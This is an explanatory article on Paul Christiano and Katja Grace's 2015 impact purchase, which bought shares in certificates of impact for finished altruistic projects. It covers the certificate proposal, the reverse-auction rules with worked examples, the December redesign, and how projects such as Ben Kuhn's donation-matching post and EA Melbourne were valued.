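# The 2015 Impact Purchase: Paul Christiano and Katja Grace's Experiment in Buying Past Altruistic Work

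## What is a certificate of impact, and what does its buyer get?

The impact purchase was a small funding programme that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran in 2015. They set aside $10,000 to buy shares in the good that finished projects had done, as they announced in *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* (2015). Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Grace was working on AI Impacts, a research project about the future of artificial intelligence that the two had started the year before. Most of the sellers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

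Christiano and Grace bought parts of "certificates of impact". A certificate of impact is a tradeable claim to the good that one activity did, issued by the people who carried it out. Christiano (2014) proposed a funding system built on such claims in *Certificates of impact*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on November 10, 2014. He pointed out that donors have to predict which projects will succeed, and that these predictions take a lot of work and are often wrong. One person may be able to do a project, another may want to fund it, and a third may know whether it is any good. Prices coordinate these people in ordinary commerce, but altruists mostly have no prices to go by.

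### How the proposal works

Someone who does something good can create a certificate for it simply by declaring it publicly. Christiano suggested that a line at the end of his post could name the certificate and its current owner, and that a press release, academic paper or open-source software could carry a similar line.

A certificate is valid if the individual or group that performed the activity issued it and if it is the only certificate for that activity. No authority checks either condition. Buyers enforce them by refusing to buy invalid certificates, which in practice means trusting the issuer, much as a grantmaker already trusts a grantee.

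Users of the system agree to treat owning the certificate for X as equivalent to doing X. Someone who would spend $100 to do a good deed should be just as happy to pay $100 for the whole certificate when someone else does it. Each buyer still judges for themselves how much a deed is worth, as grantmakers do now.

The same convention applies to the seller. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Losing a certificate*, asked sellers to treat a sale as if it undid the good the certificate represented. Someone who sells half of a certificate may then count only half of the deed as their own.

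Owners can divide a certificate into shares of any size and trade them like any other IOU. A team that finishes a project has to agree on who holds how much, just as partners in a profitable business have to divide the profits. Christiano welcomed the open argument over who had caused what. He was content to have ownership tracked by word of mouth, a bulletin board, a trusted central party or the Bitcoin blockchain.

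His main example was a malaria vaccine. Investors pay for the research. If it succeeds, the developers declare a certificate and distribute it among the investors, who sell it to a philanthropist interested in preventing malaria. She pays what she would have paid to develop the vaccine herself had she known how well it would work, or less if she doubts that this project produced it. If the research fails, the investors have nothing to sell and lose their money. The investors don't need to care about malaria as long as they can predict which projects a philanthropist will later value.

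Existing ways of giving are special cases of a system in which certificates can be bought and sold. If nobody trades, each person does whatever they think does the most good, as they do now. A grant is the purchase of a certificate before the work exists. If a volunteer finishes something unpaid and a philanthropist buys the certificate afterwards, the result is very close to a prize. A funder can also combine the two, buying some shares cheaply at the outset to get a project going and more once the results are in. Unlike grants and prizes, certificates can be resold, so a donor who spots a bargain can take it without worrying whether it would suit another donor better, since that donor can buy it later.

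### Why the price should follow the cost

Christiano also gave an economic argument for the system. He used the example of cosmology research. If everyone who values it uses certificates, then in equilibrium the price of a certificate for it equals its marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. The same argument applies to any other good.

Arbitrage is supposed to keep the price of certificates close to the cost of producing more of them. If certificates for a unit of cosmology trade at $100, a researcher who can produce a unit for $80 will do so, sell the certificate and keep $20, and will continue until the cheap opportunities run out or the price falls. A donor whose own projects cost $120 a unit would do better to stop and buy certificates at $100, which moves money from the expensive producers to the cheap ones. Christiano also concluded that, because the status quo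 is itself one way of producing certificates, trade starting from there should leave nobody worse off and should increase the total amount of good.

He added that he would not rely on this argument alone. It assumes that everybody who cares about X has joined, and it is of little use for a market with two buyers. It also depends on how sellers behave. A seller who sees the money as a windfall will accept any offer above zero, and the resulting price gives no information about what the good cost to produce. This is why sellers were asked to treat a sale as undoing the deed. *Losing a certificate* claims that if they do, the equilibrium price equals both the marginal cost of the good and what the marginal donor is willing to pay for it. Christiano and Grace granted that in some sense a consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, should always take the money, and perhaps return it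 immediately if the offer was too low.

### What the buyer of finished work obtains

In *Why certificates?* (2015), another page from the programme's website, Christiano and Grace compared buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in its manufacturer. The buyer acquires a result and has no stake in what the seller does next. The result also determines the price. When a reader asked whether a donated lottery ticket that had been a good bet but lost was still worth its expected value, Christiano and Grace answered that it was worth nothing after the drawing.

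It is less obvious what someone can do with half of the good effects of a blog post than with a car. Ben Kuhn (2015), in *I just sold half of a blog post*, tried to explain this after selling the organisers 50% of a literature review on donation matching. He compared funding charitable projects to buying shirts. Shoppers usually buy a finished shirt, whereas philanthropists usually pay before the work is done, like a customer who pays a tailor in advance. Paying afterwards puts the risk on the tailor, who earns nothing if the shirt isn't finished and so has more reason to finish it. Kuhn thought it mattered more that the buyer can see the result before paying. This is a small advantage with shirts, because most people can imagine a shirt well enough beforehand, but charitable projects are much harder to predict.

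Kuhn did not put much weight on the buyer's claim to part of his post, since readers might go on giving him nearly all the credit whatever the certificate said. He thought Christiano and Grace were mainly buying an incentive for him to do more work of the kind they would want to buy. The claim was there to prevent overselling. Without a public record that he had sold half of the post, he could sell more than 100% of it, and sellers in general would collect more reward than their work deserved.

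Christiano gave a slightly different account in a comment under Kuhn's post. He said that he and Grace were mostly buying "the altruistic impact", meaning what would remain if the project had taught its author nothing and won no recognition, as with an anonymous donation. He also expected some social credit, which he called gravy.

A certificate seems to offer its buyer two different things, a moral title to past good and an influence on future behaviour. An exchange in the comments on *Certificates of impact* partly connects them. A reader asked why he should prefer a world in which he owned certificates to one in which he did not. Christiano replied that the reader could think of them as a way of accounting for causal responsibility, but that the argument was only that things would go well if people behaved this way. On that view, the title is a convention, and the incentive is the reason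 for adopting it. Buying a certificate therefore does little good for the buyer's cause unless other people expect more purchases.

Kuhn acknowledged that this expectation was weak. He thought that the two buyers were offering some free money, but that the incentive would disappear if they stopped at the end of the year. When a reader doubted that money would motivate people who already gave their spare income to charity, Kuhn agreed that this might be true of many people for now, but hoped that a larger market would change it. In *The case for impact purchase* (2020), Linda Linsefors wrote that a buyer who wants to get money to capable people should look at who the recipients are and what they will do next, while a buyer who wants to encourage future work must make the payments predictable.

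### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Christiano had raised the most obvious difficulty himself. Some units of X, which economists call infra-marginal, cost far less than the marginal one, but their producers can still sell at the marginal price. Money therefore passes from the people who care about X to people who happened to have an easy way of doing it. Early adopters of the system suffer most. In the extreme case, buyers pay for work that would have happened anyway. Cosmology funders might, for example, buy certificates from the high-energy physicists Christiano imagined, who would have to go out of their way to avoid doing some cosmology.

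He guessed in reply that the physicists might never bother to write up their results in a form cosmologists could follow, since their own colleagues would give them no respect for it. In that case, a modest payment would make a big difference. He suspected that many cheap opportunities like this go unused, and that taking them matters more than the unearned transfers.

The impact purchase was a poor test of the guess. Before the first round, a reader pointed out that the awards were small compared with the cost of starting anything, so the money might go to activities that would have happened anyway. Christiano and Grace agreed that this was true "in large part", and noted that they were buying work from 2014. That work was done before the programme existed, so the hope of selling to it could not have motivated anyone.

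In December 2015, a commenter on *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015) argued that if the scheme makes each project it funds 10% more likely to happen, the organisers should try to buy the whole certificate for 10% of the project's altruistic value. The one-line reply was "I disagree with your use of 'should.'"

There is a decent case for that reply, although nobody in the thread made it. Suppose a project does $1,000 worth of good and takes $400 worth of someone's time. If she expects buyers to pay full value, she does the project. If she expects them to pay 10%, she would get only $100, so she doesn't do it, and neither does anyone else whose costs exceed a tenth of the good they would do. A discount meant to reflect the scheme's small influence on people would therefore reduce that influence further. Still, the commenter's arithmetic is sound for a lone buyer whose purchases hardly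 change what anyone expects, and in 2015 Christiano and Grace were close to being that buyer. Paying full price makes sense as a rule for a market that many funders have joined, but for the first funder it is closer to a subsidy, paid in the hope that others will follow.

People who disagree about this can both gain from a trade, as a commenter on *Certificates of impact* showed. In the commenter's example, a foundation believes that each dollar it spends on certificates does as much good as $2 donated to a certain charity. A sceptical donor puts the figure at 50 cents, because she thinks the work would have been done without the foundation. She has $100 to give. She borrows another $50, donates $150 to the charity, sells the whole certificate to the foundation for $50 and repays the loan. The foundation gets a $150 donation for $50, which it would expect to do only $100 worth of good if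 spent on its usual purchases. The donor gets $50 of the foundation's money moved to a charity that she thinks makes better use of it.

In *Will “impact certificates” value only impact?*, Ryan Carey proposed building the objection into the definition. He compared an artist living on a $10 million trust fund with a broke one who cannot paint without a sale. Carey argued that most people would pay more for the broke artist's certificate, because a buyer acquires the impact of having been the patron. If patronage accounts for 20% of a project's impact, buyers should be able to make the project happen for a fifth of the price, and more people might buy. Carey acknowledged that the price would then reflect the funder's contribution, so people running projects would learn less from it about the value of their work.

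Another answer involves the vaccine investors. Scott Alexander wrote in *Impact Markets* that retroactive payment on its own at best encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. For it to lead to expensive work, someone has to fund that work before it starts. Christiano's proposal allowed for such investors, but the 2015 programme bought directly from the people who had done the work.

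### What holds up the value of an old certificate

Investors will buy certificates only if they trust the resale price, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, an early commenter on the 2014 post, asked what would determine that price. A stock's value depends on the profits the firm will eventually make, but a certificate pays its owner nothing. Cotton-Barratt had earlier considered having an outside evaluator appraise a few claims at random, but had run into other difficulties. He worried most about old certificates. People might have little interest in good deeds from 80 years ago and expect that interest to keep fading, and he could not see where the price would then settle. He thought owning old certificates might become prestigious, as owning old paintings has, but he was not confident of it.

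Christiano answered that funders give certificates their value by trying to acquire them. He asked readers to imagine the US National Science Foundation buying finished research instead of funding promising proposals. Others would then buy certificates, or hire scientists in exchange for a share of the scientists' certificates, because they expected the foundation to buy them later. The foundation would have no reason to resell unless it changed its mind about what it valued. A funder who wanted to anchor the certificates' value more firmly could buy at regular intervals at a price tied to an explicit benchmark, which would serve the same purpose as Cotton-Barratt's random appraisals.

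Cotton-Barratt accepted that this could work in the short term and pressed Christiano on the long term. Christiano replied that a certificate does not need a permanent market. If a funder buys certificates for lives saved in 2000, they may never change hands after 2005, and the funder can be content with that, as it is with a grant it cannot take back. If the funder did decide to sell, other people who cared about those lives would buy before the price fell far. Prices would also change as evidence emerged about how much good a project had done, which both men considered an advantage.

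Cotton-Barratt remained "somewhat sceptical". He pointed out that certificates would pass to heirs who did not value the work and would want to sell. When he tried to imagine a world that had used the system since 1800, he could not come up with a stable one. Christiano saw no difficulty in pricing the old certificates, except that he doubted whether anyone in 2000 would care enough about the good deeds of 1800 to honour them.

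His answer protects the last owner, who wanted the good done and has it, but it does much less for anyone who buys in order to sell. The vaccine investors need a final buyer to appear within a few years and pay roughly the price they expected. If no one buys, they have made a donation they never intended. Christiano told a reader that an early version of his system would look roughly like the Health Impact Fund, a proposal to pay drug companies according to the measured health gains from their medicines. That scheme relies on a large pool of money promised years ahead. In the spring of 2015, when Kuhn sold half of his post, the only final buyers were Christiano and Grace.

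## How did the purchase work, and why did its rules change?

Christiano and Grace planned to spend the $10,000 in ten monthly rounds of $1,000. The first deadline was March 25, 2015, so the tenth round would have fallen in December. They offered to buy less than 50% of each project and let the seller choose the fraction, although in practice they accepted exactly half. An application that failed in one round competed again in every later round unless the applicant withdrew it.

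A project had to be finished and matter for the long-term future of humanity. *What we'll fund* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) gave research papers, blog posts and organised events as examples. *Impact evaluations* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) asked applicants for a clear argument that the project had done good, with whatever evidence they had, and warned that Christiano and Grace would be fairly pessimistic about anything they could not observe. This was a rule of procedure, not a belief that unobserved benefits are usually small. It was sensible because a buyer who gives full credit to claims that nobody can check will attract many such claims.

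The purchase was limited to finished work because Christiano thought predictions about projects were costly and often wrong. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, added that a funder who pays for results does not have to monitor whether grantees keep to their plans, and that people then earn money for good work instead of skill at fundraising. They also expected evaluations of past work to produce more useful information than predictions (Christiano and Grace, 2015, *Restrictions*).

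In 2016, Ben Hoffman, who had done trial work for AI Impacts, described from a worker's perspective how paying for finished work could reduce the need for management. Whenever his research took a new direction, he had to check in with AI Impacts, which slowed him down and made the work less motivating. He asked Grace whether AI Impacts might pay for projects after he had finished them. She replied that in principle this sounded like a much better deal, largely because it would take less of her time.

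Christiano and Grace acknowledged the drawback that some projects cannot start unless a large funder predicts they will succeed. They suggested that people could begin with small projects, pay for these themselves or find an interested donor, and scale up after each success. This is realistic for writing a blog post but much less so for developing a vaccine.

### The asking price

Every application included an asking price, the least money the seller would accept if the sale really undid the project's good effects. The announcement contrasted this approach with the harder question of how well the money would be spent if the seller didn't take it. The approach let sellers set a price without guessing what Christiano and Grace would otherwise do with the money.

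A page on the programme's website, titled *Certificates of impact* like Christiano's 2014 post, suggested that sellers set a price by considering how much money it would take to get them to do something else equally good. Suppose a translator would produce another equally useful translation for $800. If she sells the first one for $800 and does the second, she has replaced the good she sold and received a fair price for her labour. A price of $500 would be too low.

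This price should be higher than the fee an altruist would normally charge. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) explains that people often write a post for the EA community for less than their time is worth because they also want the post to exist. A seller who acts as if the good had never been done no longer gets that benefit, and so should charge for all their labour.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a sale could happen only if the organisers valued a project more than its seller did, and asked which projects those might be. One organiser reported having already used up the cheapest ways of turning money into time, and said that many people in EA had tighter budgets and might accept less. Anyone who was unsure could wait to see the first round's prices, which the organisers had promised to publish as a guide for later applicants.

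### The reverse auction

In a reverse auction, sellers compete for a buyer's money. According to an AI-generated abstract of *The (reverse) auction* (2015), another page from the programme's website, Christiano and Grace's version starts with a very high offer per unit of estimated impact and lowers it until expected spending matches the budget. The aim was to buy as much impact as possible by spending the whole budget without exceeding it. Kuhn explained in *I just sold half of a blog post* that the price he named determined only whether he sold, not how much he received.

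This example uses three invented projects and the simplest rule that fits the description. The budget is $1,000, and each seller offers a share of a project. The organisers have estimated how many units of good each share represents.

| Invented project | Estimated good in the share | Asking price for the share | Asking price per unit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 200 units | $200 | $1.00 | $400 |
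| Course | 300 units | $450 | $1.50 | $600 |
| Software tool | 100 units | $300 | $3.00 | No sale |

At $4 a unit, all three sellers would accept, for a total of $2,400. Once the offer drops below $3, the developer of the software tool declines. The essay and the course total 500 units, which cost exactly $1,000 at $2 a unit, so the offer stops falling there. Both remaining sellers receive more than they asked for.

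Suppose the teacher of the course asks for $550, hoping to get more than her true minimum of $450. She still receives $600, because the offer stops at the same price. If she asks for $700, she drops out when the offer falls below $2.33 a unit and loses a sale that would have paid her $150 more than her minimum. Asking for less than $450 gains her nothing, since she was going to sell anyway.

If the developer falsely claimed a minimum of $150, he would stay in the sale, and the $1,000 would have to cover 600 units. The offer would fall to about $1.67 a unit, and he would receive $167 for something he did not want to sell for less than $300. Each seller therefore does best by stating the real minimum, which makes this a truthful auction.

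The size of the units does not affect the payments. If the organisers doubled all three estimates, the offer would stop at $1 a unit instead. Christiano and Grace pointed out after the first round that systematic errors in their estimates would not matter much, because the auction used only the ratios between projects. But an error about a single project could matter a great deal. If they doubled the estimate for the essay alone, the offer would fall below $1.50 and the teacher would lose her sale, even if she had been honest.

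### Joint projects

The undo test could count the same good more than once when several people had contributed to a project. A commenter on the announcement gave the example of Harvard College Effective Altruism, a student group that had probably survived several crises only because one person or another had acted. Each of those people could reasonably ask for the value of everything the group did afterward, so a buyer who dealt with two of them would pay twice for the same work.

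The organisers replied that they did not expect to fund collaborative projects. They also suggested dividing the credit by taking the contributions in order and discounting the early ones for the chance that the project would fail anyway. The shares should then add up to 100%. When Cotton-Barratt asked whether work done for an employer belonged to the employer, they answered that neither side could sell it without a prior agreement, because people often take such jobs partly for the good they do. The same applied to charities and their donors. The organisers would buy the certificate for a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with a tax receipt as proof, but not the certificate for distributing the nets.

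The first round showed that collaborative and individual projects were hard to tell apart. Even a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, depends on the charity and its other donors. Christiano and Grace concluded that they did not care whether a project was a collaboration as long as they could evaluate the part for sale, but often they could not. For example, they declined to evaluate one applicant's work getting papers translated into Portuguese because they could not separate that work from the translators' own.

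Christiano and Grace issued new rules in April, before the second round. People could now sell anything they had done in any year, including a contribution that would have been worthless without the rest of the project. In the organisers' example of a cake for a party, someone could sell the cake, its ingredients, the flour or even 10% of the flour. They might pay $10 for the cake but only $2 for providing the ingredients or $3 for the labour. They did not know how to assign credit among the parts, so they would value each one conservatively, and the parts would usually sell for less than the whole.

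On those numbers, the baker and the person who bought the ingredients get $5 between them if they apply separately and $10 if they apply together. The rule therefore gave contributors a reason to decide among themselves how to divide the credit, which they knew much more about than the buyers did. A group could sell its project if all its members agreed on what to do with the money. If they all agreed on how to divide the certificate, any member could instead sell up to half of their own share. Christiano and Grace also said they probably would not buy work that someone had already paid for.

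A reader of the organisers' report on the second round, *Impact Purchase* (2015), questioned the requirement that shares add up to 100%. If a project would have failed had any one participant been missing, its whole result depended on each of them, so a fraction of the credit may be too small a reward. One alternative is to pay people for their marginal contribution, the difference between what the project achieves with them and what it would have achieved without them.

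The reply gave a small example of how this can go wrong. Two people can each put one unit of effort into a project whose value is the square of the total effort. Together they produce 4, while one person alone would produce 1, so each person's marginal contribution is 3. Each could instead produce 2.5 by working on something else. A buyer who pays people their marginal contributions offers each person 3, so both join the project. The buyer pays 6 for something worth 4, and the two people have given up work worth 5 to produce it.

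If the buyer instead pays 4 for the whole project, the two cannot divide the money so that both get at least 2.5. At least one of them will prefer to work elsewhere, which is the right result. When a project is the best use of everyone's time, some division will keep them all in it. If the second person could produce only 1 elsewhere, for example, the alternatives would add up to 3.5, which is less than 4. An equal split would still lead the first person to leave, but a split of 2.75 and 1.25 would satisfy both. This is why the organisers wanted people with closely connected contributions to negotiate with one another.

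The opposite case, where each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, is easier. Marginal contributions then add up to less than the total, so everyone can receive their own and the group can divide what is left.

In their reply, the organisers also acknowledged a flaw on the buyers' side that dividing credit differently could not fix. A certificate sells for what the highest bidder will pay, but its price should reflect the deed's value to everyone who cares about it. If a deed costs $100 and two funders each value it at $60, it is worth doing, but neither would pay enough for the certificate to cover the cost. Ordinary donations have a similar problem, and the organisers thought certificates would need to be combined with some other idea to solve it.

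### The December redesign

By mid-December, Christiano and Grace had spent only $5,000, in five rounds, although at one round a month the programme should have been almost finished. In *Final Round of the Impact Purchase*, posted on December 16, they announced that they would spend the other $5,000 that month under much simpler rules. Sellers now had to submit only a one-sentence description and a price, and could include a link. The organisers would investigate the offers they were most likely to accept, and could negotiate if a price was close. Sellers could still back out. Earlier applicants did not need to reapply, although the organisers expected to ask them for new prices.

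Replacing the auction with negotiation ended the attempt to make honesty the seller's best strategy. Under the old rules, a seller gained nothing by asking for more than their real minimum. In a negotiation, a high opening price could get the seller more money, and Christiano openly recommended that people submit blog posts with a high estimate of their value.

He gave two reasons for the change: trying to reward honesty had made the process much more burdensome for the organisers and sellers, and the incentives were never going to be very good with repeated rounds and more than one buyer. The organisers had been more optimistic earlier in the year. In February they said they would preserve sellers' incentive to be truthful even if other funders joined. In April they were considering an auction with several buyers and told sellers that it would make no difference to their strategy.

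A commenter was surprised that additional buyers could be a problem, since the stock market has a huge number of them and its incentives work very well. The reply was that competition usually improves incentives, but the added complexity quickly destroys a specific guarantee of second-price auctions, which is that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

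Published prices were the organisers' main example. If buyers can see that someone sold cheaply in one round, they may offer that person less in the next, so a cheap sale can be worse than no sale. A seller who expects this should ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. The rule against buying more than half of a project probably made this problem worse, because every seller kept at least half and might hope to sell more later. But the organisers had good reason to publish prices, because without them newcomers could hardly tell whether it was worth applying. Other problems seemed easier to avoid, but only with increasingly strict rules for every buyer, such as a ban on lowering an offer for the same item.

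For a programme with $1,000 to spend in each round, giving up the guarantee was reasonable. The auction protected the organisers against exaggerated asking prices, but they still had to estimate the value of every serious application, which they had found hard to do fast enough to be worthwhile for such small sums. Under the new rules they could skip any project whose price looked too high.

Another commenter thought the organisers were rushing to spend the remaining money because the year was ending, as academics do with expiring grants, and suggested adding it to the 2016 budget. The organisers replied that several of the most promising earlier applicants were willing to move to the new format, and that spending the money quickly would not necessarily waste any of it. Few new people applied in a given month unless the organisers did something to attract them, and the organisers wanted to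 save time.

The comparison with academic grants was loose, since Christiano and Grace were choosing among finished projects, some of which they had already examined. The rush mainly affected newcomers, who had four days to apply before the December 20 deadline. The organisers also pointed out that they had never announced how much they would spend in 2016, so it would have been hard to show that any money they carried over was extra.

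## What was bought, and how were the prices reached?

In the first three rounds, Christiano and Grace bought shares in a blog post, a series of parties and the founding of a local EA group. Two other buyers joined them in round 3: Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had doubted in 2014 that old certificates would hold their value, and an Effective Altruism Forum member who goes by Larks.

| Round | Project | Share | Buyer | Price | Whole-project price | Price per $1 of estimated value |
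|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donation-matching post | 50% | Christiano and Grace | $600 | $1,200 | $2.00 |
| 1 | Wrap parties | 3% | Christiano and Grace | $400 | $13,333 | $2.67 |
| 2 | Founding of EA Melbourne | 1/70 | Christiano and Grace | $1,000 | $70,000 | $1.00 |
| 3 | Founding of EA Melbourne | 1/70 | Christiano and Grace | $1,700 | $119,000 | $1.70 |
| 3 | Founding of EA Melbourne | 0.4% | Cotton-Barratt | $200 | $50,000 | $0.71 |
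| 3 | Wrap parties | 9.9% | Larks | $1,000 | about $10,100 | $2.02 |
| 3 | Donation-matching post | 1/3 | Cotton-Barratt | $400 | $1,200 | $2.00 |

The whole-project price is the price of the share scaled up to 100%. The last column divides this price by what Christiano and Grace thought the project was worth, whoever bought the share.

The post was Kuhn's *Does Donation Matching Work?*, a review of research on fundraising drives in which a large donor promises to match other people's donations. Oliver Habryka organised the wrap parties, which celebrated the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean founded EA Melbourne in 2013.

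### Three valuations

Christiano and Grace measured each project's value in "stimulated EA donations", the number of dollars of extra giving by the EA movement that would be as good as the project. *Impact purchase first round results* explains their reasoning for Kuhn's post and the parties.

For the post, they estimated that EA and related groups moved about $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that a full understanding of how matching works would improve these drives by about $6,000 a year. This is little more than 1%, partly because some of the evidence would not apply to every drive and the information would spread imperfectly. They judged that Kuhn had supplied 1/30 of a full understanding, which made his post worth $200 a year, or $600 over three years.

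The result depends heavily on the 1/30 figure, for which they gave no argument. If Kuhn had supplied a tenth of a full understanding, the post would be worth $1,800. They also thought in retrospect that three years was too short. As a check, they considered how many people had read the post and how it might affect smaller matching drives, and found $600 plausible. About 300 people had read it when Kuhn applied, and about 1,500 after it appeared on Hacker News, a link-sharing site.

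For the parties, they used a list of events to estimate that 1,300 people had attended. They thought central organisation had doubled attendance, and they gave Habryka half of the credit for the increase because local organisers had also had to do more work. His share was therefore a quarter of the total attendance, worth $4,875 at $15 per guest, which they rounded up to $5,000.

The $15 was a guess based on several other guesses: what the EA movement and LessWrong, a related online community, were worth in donations; how much of their growth came from outreach; how much of that outreach the parties accounted for; and how many guests were new and would become more involved. The attendance figure is much more certain than the value per guest, but an error in either changes the final estimate by the same proportion.

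EA Melbourne was harder to price because Christiano and Grace were valuing the start of a group that had continued without its founders. In their round 2 report, *Impact Purchase*, they estimated that the EA community in Melbourne was worth about $100,000 a year, counting only donations and what it would cost EA organisations to replace the people who had gone to work for them. They expected the benefits to last at least five years, for a total of $500,000. After a few conversations, they attributed 10% of this to the formal group and the rest to other causes, such as the local LessWrong group and individual members.

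Those steps give $50,000, but the published valuation was $70,000. Christiano and Grace mentioned further benefits, including the group's likely role in building a larger community, but they used these to defend the 10%, which they thought would probably be too high without them. Counting seven years of benefits instead of five would give $70,000, as would raising the annual figure to $140,000. They did not explain the extra $20,000.

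Christiano and Grace also had to decide how much of the group's success was due to Carey and McLean. Their estimate covered the first six months and treated the two as almost entirely responsible for founding the group. It was too high because other people had helped run the group during that time, and too low because it left out the good that the founding would do later. Christiano and Grace assumed these errors cancelled out.

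### Prices compared with values

The auction was supposed to pay every seller in a round the same amount per unit of estimated good. In round 1, however, the published figures show that the buyers paid $2.00 per dollar of value in Kuhn's post and $2.67 per dollar of value in the parties. The rates would have been equal if the $400 paid for the parties had bought a 4% share, but Christiano and Grace reported the share as 3%, and did so again when they resold it. They did not explain the difference.

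In *Explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn attributed the high prices to the small number of sellers and expected them to fall. They fell in round 2, when there were twelve submissions instead of eight and the organisers paid $1 for each dollar of estimated value. But the new rules may have mattered as much as the number of applicants. From round 2 the organisers accepted work from any year, including EA Melbourne's founding in 2013, which they valued so highly that buying 1/70 of it used up the month's budget.

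In round 3, the organisers spent their usual $1,000, plus $700 from reselling older certificates, on another 1/70 of EA Melbourne, at a price equivalent to $119,000 for the whole project. In the same round, Cotton-Barratt bought 0.4% of the project from Carey and McLean at a price equivalent to $50,000 for the whole. At his price, the organisers' $1,700 would have bought 3.4% of the project instead of about 1.4%.

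The gap is partly explained by the fact that Christiano and Grace were not trying to get a bargain. They told potential buyers that they could not really make money, because the people they traded with always received all the gains. Asking prices were private, so outsiders could not reconstruct either figure. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the arbitrage in Christiano's theory. In a working market, someone would have bought EA Melbourne at $50,000 and sold it to the organisers at $119,000 until the two prices were equal.

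The resales came closer to what Christiano had hoped for. Larks bought 3% of the parties from the organisers for $300 and another 6.9% from Habryka for $700, and was pleased to have paid a lower price than the organisers had. Cotton-Barratt bought a third of Kuhn's post for what it had cost the organisers. By their own estimates, the organisers gave up $350 worth of good in their sales to Larks and Cotton-Barratt. They received $700, which bought about $410 worth of EA Melbourne even at the high price. If Larks and Cotton-Barratt valued their purchases at more than they paid, everyone gained.

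The same estimates make the programme as a whole look expensive. After three rounds the organisers had spent $3,000, not counting the money they recovered through resales. They held 2/70 of EA Melbourne and a sixth of Kuhn's post, which they valued at $2,000 and $100. Taken literally, this means donating the $3,000 would have done more good. However, the estimates were meant for comparing projects, not as amounts of real money. Christiano and Grace also thought the $100,000 a year for Melbourne significantly understated the community's impact. And the calculation leaves out whatever the purchases did to encourage future work.

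### What they did not buy

Christiano and Grace evaluated five of the eight projects in round 1 and judged the other three too hard to evaluate. These were the work on Portuguese translations, Kuhn's teaching at SPARC (a summer programme for high-school students), and Habryka's mentoring of promising effective altruists. Kuhn's teaching was difficult to separate from other people's contributions, and Christiano himself was involved. Christiano and Grace did not know how to assess the value of Habryka's mentoring.

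A forum user called Telofy offered a $100 donation to GiveDirectly. Christiano and Grace valued each dollar given to GiveDirectly at no more than 20 cents of stimulated EA donations, because some EA giving went to work on AI and global catastrophic risks, which they were much more excited about, and because they thought stimulating EA donations had other advantages. The $100 donation was thus equivalent to at most $20 of stimulated EA donations. Even at the highest rate in the table, they would have paid about $53 for all of it, so a donor who wanted the $100 back could not sell.

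The discount also makes Kuhn's own sale look like a better deal for the organisers. He wrote that they had paid almost double what the same impact would have cost through the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. This is true if a dollar given to those charities counts as a full dollar of stimulated EA donations. With the fivefold discount, $2 given to GiveDirectly would have bought at most 40 cents' worth of good, while $2 spent on Kuhn's post bought a dollar's worth.

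The smallest valuation was for a computer science event at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where the applicant had led activities for 25 children for about 90 minutes. To compare this with EA work, the organisers imagined repeating it about two million times, enough to give every American child in one school year ten sessions. They guessed that this would do 1/100,000 as much good as a well-targeted grant the size of the annual US budget for research and science, which they put at roughly $1 trillion. That made the scaled-up programme worth $10 million and the single event worth $5. They called the evaluation ridiculous, said they had done it to see how it turned out, and did not endorse the method for choosing between very different causes.

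Christiano and Grace valued Gina Stuessy's work organising EA Madison, a small local group, at $1,000. Its meetups had attracted six or seven people each, for a total of about 50 hours of attention, which they valued at $20 an hour. They thought the number of hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They also predicted that their valuation would rise once they could see some of the results, because they were deliberately offering less for benefits that were still hard to assess. Sellers with young projects therefore had a reason to wait, and in round 2 Christiano and Grace had mostly held off buying projects whose effects had not yet appeared.

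Alexei Andreev's *Maximizing donations via a job*, a LessWrong post with advice on finding work, had the second-highest known valuation, after EA Melbourne. Christiano and Grace contacted a handful of people who might have used the advice. They guessed that 5 to 15 people had benefited significantly, by $5,000 to $10,000 a year each, for one to a few years. From this they estimated $200,000 in extra earnings before tax. If "a few" means three, the total could be anywhere from $25,000 to $450,000.

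They valued the post at $20,000, or 10% of the extra earnings. They guessed that the readers would spend about a tenth of the money, or somewhat more, on cost-effective ways to improve the future. Some of the remaining gain was probably a loss to another applicant or an employer, and much of the credit belonged to the readers who acted on the advice. Despite the valuation, Andreev sold nothing in the first three rounds.

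Joao Fabiano submitted two pieces of research. One compared modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, with caffeine as a way to improve thinking. The organisers thought he had made an interesting case but had not credibly answered the main empirical questions, so they doubted it would persuade many people to switch. They tried to value the work by asking what it would cost to get a similar benefit from funding experiments or a critical review, but gave no figure.

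Fabiano's other submission was a chapter of his doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of value, Yudkowsky's idea that no short formula captures what people care about. Christiano and Grace were so uncertain and sceptical about its content that they doubted they would value it more than Fabiano did, and they did not evaluate it in detail. Larks thought the chapter was quite valuable and said this was probably the biggest disagreement with Christiano. Larks estimated how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would need to produce something similar, how good the chapter was by MIRI's standards, and what MIRI paid researchers. Larks then applied a large discount because the chapter was part of a thesis, but was unsure how to account for that.

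Larks did not buy any of the chapter either, presumably because the gap between Larks's valuation and the seller's was larger for the parties. A valuable project could still fail to sell if its author also valued it highly.

Kuhn also submitted *I just sold half of a blog post*, but the organisers did not evaluate it because buying an advertisement for their own programme seemed too self-serving.

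### The cost of evaluation

The organisers thought that evaluating small projects quickly was hard partly because the projects differed so much. They expected it to become easier with practice and with more prices to compare. *Impact purchase first round results* compares the task to shopping for ketchup. Someone who had never bought food would have to work out how ketchup contributed to their goals in life, but experienced shoppers already know roughly what a bottle is worth to them and only have to decide whether a better one is worth another ten cents. Established prices for research blogging would similarly let a buyer judge Kuhn's post against other posts. The organisers also expected to reuse common estimates, such as the value of attracting one new person to EA.

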